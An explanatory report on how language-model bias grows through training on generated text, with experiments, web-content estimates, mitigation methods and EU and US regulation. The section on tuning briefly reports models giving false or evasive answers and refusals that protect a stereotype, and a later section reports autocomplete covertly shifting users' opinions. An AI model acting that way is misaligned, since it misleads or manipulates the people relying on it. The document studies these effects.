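Human text can prevent collapse without preventing bias, because it contains its own biases. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this with the political slant of news in *Bias Amplification* (2024). They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model rewrite the articles, trained the next version on the rewrites, and repeated this for ten rounds. A separate program classified the slant of each generated article.

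After training on the real articles, 54% of the model's output leaned right. That share rose to 68% by the sixth round, while the writing degenerated into repetition. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round, the writing kept its quality and only 42% of the output leaned right at the end. Keeping all the earlier training text worked about as well.

In a second test, GPT-2 started from centrist articles only. Keeping 10% of them again prevented collapse, but the share of centrist output rose from 73% to 88%. Every article in that training set was centrist, so a perfect copy would score 100%, and the rise brought the model closer to its human source. The rise therefore doesn't support the conclusion by Wang, Wu and colleagues that a remedy for collapse doesn't necessarily stop bias amplification. The test does show that human text can't correct a slant that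 it shares.

The program also always chose the most likely next word, the setting most prone to exaggeration. Some of the slant appeared before any model had trained on generated text. In one article about immigration, "undocumented immigrants" became "illegal immigrants" in every round, starting with the model trained only on human writing.

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers had the model continue news articles and fine-tuned it on the results three times. The right-leaning share of its output rose from 56% to 71%. When they fine-tuned it on real articles instead, the share rose only to 60%.

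Even the real articles raised the figure because the researchers reduced the share of left-leaning articles in each round. They did this to imitate users leaving a service that works badly for them, which is another way a loop can shrink a group's presence in the data. But the study assumed that users would leave and did not observe any who did. Its results on accuracy are more encouraging because the gap between groups tended to shrink, but the groups in that test were easy and hard mathematics questions, not people.

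### Five rounds of biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) examines gender and occupation, so it tests social bias more directly than research on political slant does. The researchers trained a small model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies to replace the old ones, and they trained it on those. They did this five times.

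The model generated text in two ways. In *seeded* generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of each text was still human-written. In *few-shot* generation, the prompt contained three real biographies from one profession, and the model wrote a new one. In the main version of the experiment, called recursive, each round continued training the model from the round before.

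To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues gave the model real biographies it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession *c*, they subtracted the model's accuracy for women from its accuracy for men, and then combined the differences:

gap = √[(1/28) Σ_c (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²].

Squaring means a bias against men in one profession can't cancel out a bias against women in another. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the control, the model trained on the same human biographies again and again.

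| Extra rounds | Gap: seeded | Gap: few-shot | Gap: human text | MMLU: seeded | MMLU: few-shot | MMLU: human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 42.14 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 12.57 | 41.97 | 40.55 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 11.31 | 39.54 | 38.80 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 12.44 | 35.54 | 29.23 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 12.57 | 33.82 | 26.85 | 34.57 |
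| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | – | 32.08 | 24.63 | – |

With seeded generation, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 points. It did not rise in the control, so repeated training on biographies alone can't explain the increase, and the generated text must have contributed.

Attorneys and nurses account for much of the overall change. When the model had to tell attorneys from paralegals, its accuracy was 21 points higher for male attorneys than for female attorneys at the start and 49 points higher at the end, as it mistook more female attorneys for paralegals. For nurses, accuracy was higher for women, and the gap grew from 9 to 43 points as the model mistook more male nurses for physicians. Without these two professions, the overall gap would have risen only from about 13.0 to 15.6 points.

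The other two tests of bias gave conflicting results. On SoFA, which measures how much the probability of stereotyped sentences varies with the gendered term in them, the score doubled from 0.509 to 1.020. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with an alternative, the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 57.8% of pairs at the start and 55.6% at the end. Neither test has results for the control, so some of the increase on SoFA may come from repetition.

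With few-shot generation, the gap peaked at 18.82 and then fell to 13.45, but by then the model's MMLU score was near chance and it recognised fewer professions correctly overall. The smaller gap doesn't mean the model became fairer, because a model that guessed every profession would have no gap.

### Does bias grow before quality falls?

Proskurina and colleagues call their result "fairness collapse" and argue that bias rises before the usual signs of model collapse appear. If so, a developer who watched only for falling quality would miss the early rise in bias.

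Part of their evidence is that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55 with seeded generation. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and generated text is easier to predict. Wang, Wu and colleagues also saw perplexity improve while their model's writing deteriorated. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the quality of the text was maintained.

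The MMLU scores support the claim for the first round, when the gap rose by 2.7 points with seeded generation and the score barely changed. After that, it is less clear which changed first. Between the first and third rounds, the score fell by more than six points while the gap hardly changed. The gap's largest jump came in the fourth round, after the score had already fallen a long way.

The control is better evidence than the timing. After four extra rounds, the model trained on human text had lost almost as much on MMLU as the seeded model (they scored 34.57 and 33.82), so most of that loss came from repeated training on a few biographies. But the bias gap was 12.57 with human text and 20.37 with seeded text. Generated text therefore widened the gap by nearly eight points but lowered the MMLU score by less than one.

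The pattern also appeared when the researchers started every round from the same earlier model, so that training did not accumulate. With seeded generation, the gap reached 17.51 after one round, with no loss on MMLU, and was 17.92 after five. The gap grew early and then levelled off, which is closer to Taori and Hashimoto's bounded feedback than to growth without limit.

The Llama 3.1 results only partly support the claim. The model's MMLU score fell by less than two points over the three rounds, but its writing became less coherent in the first round, when its political slant also began to grow.

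All of this evidence comes from small experiments. Proskurina and colleagues used one tiny model and give no margins of error, and some of their figures vary widely between rounds. The gap for physicians went from 5 to 44 to 12 points in three successive rounds of seeded training. They also measured how well the model recognises professions in human writing, so the gap doesn't measure how stereotyped the model's own biographies became.

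By contrast, *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025) found that bias can shrink as well as grow. Kattamuri and colleagues started with 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had Google's Gemma 2 write new ones from them for three generations. Gender bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the first instructions had little of it, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when they had a lot. They infer that bias moves towards a level typical of the model.

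That is plausible, but they never retrained the model, so its own tendencies stayed fixed, whereas in the full loop those tendencies can shift too. When the experiment ended, the most biased set was also still far from the supposed resting level of 0.11 to 0.13. A simple count of stereotyped pronouns rose in two of the three sets and stayed about the same in the third.

### How much generated text is there?

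The experiments mostly use text that is half or entirely generated. The web contains a smaller share, though estimates vary with what researchers count. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that around half of new English-language articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025. That share grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT but has since stalled.

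New pages are only part of what a developer collects. In a sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in 10%, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random selection, according to Pew's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Pew's count also includes human writing edited with AI, and the detection program misclassifies some pages.

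At these levels, the bias in the engineer example grows only slightly. "He" would settle at 70.2% with 10% generated text and at 71.1% with 35%. The real effect could be larger, because the output of tuned models differs from human text far more than output sampled at a temperature of 0.9, but the large amount of human text still limits it.

Developers also generate training text on purpose, for instance to teach a model to follow instructions. Generated text can make up a much larger share of the data at that stage than it does on the open web, and companies rarely disclose the share. Bias is therefore more likely to build up through deliberate synthetic data than through web text. Developers can also control synthetic data more easily, because they know which text a model wrote.

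### Is each new generation of models more biased?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that biases already compound in this way, so that "each new model embodies these distortions more deeply than the last". They say this happens partly because biased output influences people's decisions, and the results of those decisions become part of the text and feedback used to train the next model.

They support the first step with the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which people followed a biased system's recommendations. They cite nothing for the second step. To show that it happens, researchers would have to find the effects of such decisions in later training data, and then in a model.

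Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite five papers for the claim that many biases increase from one generation of models to the next, including studies of implicit bias by Bai, Wang and colleagues, of dialect by Hofmann and colleagues, and of invented groups by Wu and colleagues. These three studies tested existing models and didn't retrain any on generated text. Newer models differ from older ones in size, human training data and tuning, any of which could increase a bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also write that covert biases grow as models get larger, which is a different explanation from training on generated text. Wu and colleagues generally found stronger biases in newer models, but the groups were invented for the study, so the models can't have learned these biases from earlier models' writing.

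Some biases have grown in newer models, but others have shrunk or reversed, so it is too sweeping to say that bias grows with each new model. Apsel and Jones found much less implicit bias in OpenAI's o3 than in GPT-4.1, and GPT-2's preference for male characters reversed in GPT-4o.

Researchers could test this properly by training two models in the same way, one on a normal collection of web text and one on the same collection without the generated pages, and comparing what they write. Programs that detect generated text are probably good enough to attempt this with an open model, but outsiders would need more access to do it with commercial models. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask companies to disclose their data sources and keep old models available, which would at least let researchers track a bias from one version to the next.

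## What reduces the harm?

Keeping human text in the training set limits how much bias can grow from one model to the next, but it also preserves the biases in that text. Developers can try to change the text before training. Other remedies come later and target the model's output, its readers, or the people and companies that use it.

### Balancing the training text

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) describes a system for reducing bias in text, tested on a collection with 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. The system removes sentences with strong stereotypes, then adds copies of other sentences with the group changed, a method called *counterfactual data augmentation*. For example, it keeps "The engineer said he would review the code" and adds a copy with "she" in place of "he". The augmentation reduced the gender imbalance, measured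 as distance from an even split, from 22 percentage points to 8.

Swapping words blindly produces many bad sentences. A reviewer who checked samples of 100 sentences found that this method handled 40% correctly for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. A more careful version, in which a language model checks grammar, facts and context, raised these figures to 77%, 78% and 46%. But it rejected most swaps for age and religion, so those imbalances fell by only 6% and 7%. Religion is harder to swap than gender because writers tend to mention someone's religion only when it is relevant, whereas they use "he" and "she" in sentences about anything. An article about Ramadan, for example, makes no sense if "Christians" replaces "Muslims". The method therefore works worst for religious minorities, who are among the groups that most need it.

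Görge and colleagues then trained three small models further on the text they had balanced for gender. They also trained each model on the original, unbalanced text, to separate the effect of balancing from that of extra training. Many earlier studies compared such a model only with the same model before the further training. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A CrowS-Pairs score of 50% means no preference for stereotypes, and the ideal BBQ score is 0. The last two columns show how far the model's completions of sentences such as "The nurse is a" were from an even split between men and women.

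| Version of the model | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 64.1% | 0.112 | 21 points towards women | 29 points towards men |
| Trained on original text | 60.3% | 0.016 | 10 points towards women | 30 points towards men |
| Trained on balanced text | 62.5% | 0.077 | 24 points towards women | 3 points towards women |

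On both standard tests, training on the original text reduced bias more than training on the balanced text did. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would have attributed to balancing an improvement that extra training alone could produce. The model's score on a test of common sense fell from 60% to 55% after training on the balanced text, but it fell to 54% after training on the original text, so the balancing probably didn't cause the drop.

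After training on the balanced text, the model no longer skewed towards men for stereotypically male jobs, but it linked stereotypically female jobs with women more strongly than after training on the original text. Görge and colleagues had added sentences only about the underrepresented group, women, so the new text contained nothing to weaken the link between women and nursing. In the smallest model, the simple word swaps overcorrected, leaving even stereotypically male jobs skewed 35 points towards women.

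The extra training used 18.7 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the text these models had already learned from. Balancing the main training text, as Görge and colleagues recommend, might work better, but testing that is much more expensive.

### Making output match the data

Another approach constrains what the model generates rather than changing the data. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) starts from a theoretical game in which a generator receives valid examples one at a time, such as snippets of Java code, and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. A generator could win while covering only a narrow range, for instance by drawing only cats when the examples are pictures of many animals.

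*Representative generation* rules this out. At every step, the generator has to produce a probability distribution instead of a single output, and for each group *A* the distribution has to satisfy

Pr_{*x*∼μ_t}[*x* ∈ *A*] ≈ (1/*d*) Σ_i **1**[*x*_i ∈ *A*].

Here μ_t is the generator's distribution at step *t*, and *x*₁ to *x*_d are the distinct examples it has seen so far. The term **1**[*x*_i ∈ *A*] is 1 if *x*_i belongs to group *A* and 0 otherwise, so the right-hand side is the group's share of the examples. If a third of the animals are rabbits, about a third of the output must be rabbits.

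A language model that met this condition could not exaggerate a 70% majority of male engineers to 84%, or erase a small minority. But it would keep the original imbalance, because the condition uses the data as the standard. Peale and colleagues suggest giving the generator "gold-standard" data that reflect the values a developer wants, so someone has to choose the right proportions first.

The rule counts only distinct examples, which further limits its protection. An article that a thousand websites have copied counts once, so a group's share under the rule can differ from its share of what people read. Matching a group's overall share also doesn't prevent stereotyped roles. A model could write the right number of Latino characters but make them all struggling students, unless the developer also defined "Latino star students" as a group.

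Peale and colleagues prove that representative generation is possible in principle for any finite set of groups that don't overlap, provided the possible languages can be listed one by one. But they also prove that no generator can achieve it in every case by asking only a finite number of yes-or-no questions at each step about whether an item is valid or belongs to a group. A finite number is enough when the generator doesn't have to represent groups. These theorems concern idealised generators, and a real model might come close enough to be useful.

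### Tuning and instructions

Preference tuning, the remedy companies rely on most, reduces overt bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that it teaches a model to state the unbiased answer while the biased association still drives its decisions. They add that the tuning doesn't appear to affect covert bias at all. GPT-4's contrasting adjectives for African Americans and for speakers of African American English support the first claim.

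Reasoning before answering sharply reduced Claude Opus 4.1's implicit bias, but other models hardly improved, so developers can't count on it. If a model has to notice a stereotype before it can avoid it, reasoning will help least when the clue to a person's group is subtle, such as a dialect or a surname.

Correcting for bias can also make answers false, as when Claude denied that military fitness requirements differ for men and women. It can make answers evasive too. Google's AI Overviews replaced their warnings about nationalities with generic answers, which did little harm because nationality was irrelevant to the question. But a patient who asks about a disease that is more common in one ethnic group needs a direct answer. Refusals can even protect a stereotype, as with o3-mini. A developer who counts only biased answers would record all of these as successes.

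### Labels and warnings

A label tells readers that a model wrote something. In the EU, transparency duties under Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, and there is a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But a label doesn't show what might be wrong with the text, and it could increase the text's influence. Neither of two experiments suggests that labels protect readers. People in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces deferred more to answers they believed came from AI, and in the Spanish experiment, mentioning AI made no difference to agreement with stereotypes.

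Learning about bias does at least change people's attitudes toward AI. *GLEaN* (2026) reports an experiment in which people learned about bias in image generators. Their average trust in AI output fell from 3.64 to 3.13, and their belief that AI treats groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64. The effects were slightly larger when the information was in a table than in the other format, but the difference was not statistically significant. But someone who trusts AI less in general may still miss a stereotype in a particular story, and may also start to doubt accurate answers.

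Warnings have a mixed record, and they failed in the research on biased autocomplete. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, this surprised the lead researcher, Sterling Williams-Ceci, because warning people beforehand and debriefing them afterwards had both worked against misinformation in earlier studies. Misinformation usually consists of claims that a reader can reject one at a time, but a writer who has developed an argument around an AI's suggestions may by then regard it as their own.

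Late disclosure also had little effect in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Participants chose a book and then learned which products were sponsored. The share who kept their choice fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the condition. Some who kept their choice presumably still wanted the book, so the small drop doesn't only reflect failed correction.

Warnings helped when ChatGPT argued openly for an economic view, and when people could check an AI's advice against a picture. A warning may need to give readers something they can act on. "This model usually portrays engineers as men" might work better than "AI can be biased". But a company would first have to measure the pattern and be willing to publish it.

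### Showing uncertainty or several answers

Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" in a model's output helped people answer medical questions, but they suit only questions with a right answer. They don't suit a story about an engineer, because a story has no right answer.

Showing readers several samples helps only if the samples differ, so it helps least with the most skewed models. If 70% of the engineers in a model's stories are men, a reader who sees three stories about an engineer has a 66% chance of seeing at least one woman (1 − 0.7³). If tuning has raised the share of men to 95%, the chance is 14%.

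A summary of many samples, such as "In 95 of 100 stories, the engineer was a man", would make a skew in the model's output obvious. However, a reader might mistake 95% for the share of real engineers who are men. Including the actual workforce figure would help.

Changing one word in a query often reveals more than drawing more samples, as the searches about Algerians and Italians showed. A company could run such comparisons automatically and withhold an answer that changes when it shouldn't. Readers then wouldn't have to make the comparisons themselves, but someone would still have to decide which differences are legitimate.

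### Bias tests and human review

Wilson and colleagues also tested a remedy in their hiring experiment, in which people closely followed moderately biased recommendations. Half of the participants took an Implicit Association Test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test took about five minutes and measured how strongly they associated race with status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias.

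Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by up to 13%. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. For low-status jobs, preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6%, so a remedy that weakens stereotypes can still keep some minority applicants from getting an interview.

The evidence for this effect is modest. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' scores on the test didn't help predict their choices, so the test may have worked simply by making them think about race. Some may have guessed what the researchers were studying. Participants also chose candidates straight after the test, whereas a recruiter may have had bias training months earlier.

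Wilson and colleagues found that the test shifted choices across all conditions, including the one without AI, though the AI's recommendations had a larger effect. They don't report that the test made people follow the AI's advice less closely.

Human review is already common. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without it. A reviewer can consider unusual circumstances, explain a decision and answer for it, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a reviewer to notice moderate bias in one shortlist. Asking the AI for explanations isn't a dependable solution, because their effect on overreliance varies with the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task.

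Review could probably catch more bias if employers organised it differently. A recruiter could record a first choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, which would at least show how often the recommendation changes the outcome. Someone else could compare interview rates between groups across hundreds of decisions to measure bias that is invisible in any single shortlist.

### A public register of model biases

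Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a public register of biases in language models, with results from independent audits. The auditors would use a shared set of indirect tests and keep track of its versions, so that people could compare models and see whether new ones are getting better or worse. The register would cover overt and covert bias, and extend beyond race and gender to matters such as judging character from faces. Auditors would also get access to versions of a model from successive stages of training, to find out at which stage a bias arises.

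Publication alone would not be enough, in their view, so they borrow four incentives from other industries:

- **Home appliances:** regulators would set minimum standards and tighten them over time, so that no new model could be more biased than the current standard allows.
- **Medicines:** regulators could bar a highly biased model from high-stakes uses.
- **Cars:** developers would pay a tax that rises with a model's bias and its sales or use.
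- **Construction:** developers would share liability with the companies that use their models, and bear more of it if they had failed to disclose a bias.

The register is the most useful part of the proposal, because much of the existing evidence comes from separate studies with different models, prompts and scores. The tax and the minimum standards are harder to justify at present, because both require a reliable measure of how biased a model is, and the existing measures can disagree widely. Görge and colleagues' balanced text removed the skew in one set of jobs and increased it in another. Developers would also have a reason to train for the official tests, so auditors would have to keep renewing them. Models already score almost perfectly on BBQ while writing stories full of stereotypes.

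Liability avoids some of these problems because a court can examine one harmful decision without ranking every model. Marin-Llobet and colleagues admit that all their proposals may prove "laughably inadequate". Lehr owns equity in Cangrade, a company that works on debiasing machine learning models, although it doesn't build language models and did not fund the paper.

### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

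The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to look for biases in their data and reduce them. But the EU postponed these rules in July 2026. For uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A chatbot that writes a stereotyped story is generally not a high-risk system, so the delay mainly affects decisions about people. Other laws can apply in the meantime, as the Munich injunction against Google shows.

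A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the same reform added an Article 4a, which gives companies a legal basis for using specially protected personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, to detect bias. This removes an obstacle, because a company can hardly check whether its software disadvantages Muslims if it is not allowed to know which applicants are Muslim. Article 4a is already in force.

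In the United States, Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, lists what the state removed, including the duties to take care to avoid discrimination and to assess a system's impact. EPIC had supported stronger protections.

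The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must document a system's known limitations and explain how people should review its output. Companies that use the system must notify the people affected and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, describe the system's role in it.

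People can also have incorrect personal data changed and ask for human review, but the signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, limits both rights. The company has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could have a wrong date in a generated assessment corrected, but could not demand a correction if the assessment called them "less of a leader" because of a stereotype.

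The law's liability rules resemble what Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose. If someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the court divides fault between the developer and the company that used the system. A developer is liable only if the company used the system in a way the developer had, for example, intended, documented or marketed. Neither side can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

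While companies adapt to the new duties, the state's attorney general plans to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations," according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

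California's rules start on the same day but treat human review differently. They cover only systems that make significant decisions without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A reviewer counts as involved if they understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. People in the hiring experiment had that authority and could read every résumé, yet they mostly followed the AI. A company can therefore avoid California's rules by adding a reviewer who still follows the AI's biased recommendations. Colorado's law also covers systems that only assist a decision, which fits the evidence better.

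### Do bias rules conflict with accuracy?

The US government argues that laws against biased output can make AI less accurate. When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's original AI discrimination law, it told the court that the law distorted the output of AI models, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). The department also argued that the law would force developers to discriminate by race and sex.

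In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went further and proposed a policy under which companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that the proposal singles out Colorado's law, although the state had already repealed it.

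Critics dispute the legal theory. Fentonmiller (2026) objects in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the FTC identifies no deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court rulings on free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government must not make itself the arbiter of truth. The policy was still a proposal when they wrote in August.

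The FTC and Campbell and colleagues both assume that people expect a model's answers to be true. The FTC infers that developers shouldn't steer the answers, but this protects consumers only if unsteered answers are accurate. A base model reproduces what people chose to write and adds distortions of its own, and tuning steers every commercial chatbot in some direction.

Whether a correction reduces accuracy depends on what it corrects. Removing the false age gap between men and women from GPT-4o mini's résumés would make its output more accurate, but erasing the difference between men's and women's military fitness requirements would make it less accurate. A blanket rule for or against steering would therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

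Equal treatment conflicts with accuracy when a real difference between groups helps to predict something, such as whether a borrower will repay. Forbidding a lender to use that difference may make its predictions slightly worse. The loss of accuracy shrinks as the lender learns more about each applicant, but it may not disappear, and lawmakers have to decide whether equal treatment is worth any extra errors that remain.

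The FTC is mainly concerned with changes that developers don't disclose, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). A developer might therefore satisfy both sides by correcting a bias and publishing what it changed. This would help auditors, who could check the correction, more than ordinary readers, who seldom open even the sources cited in a search summary.
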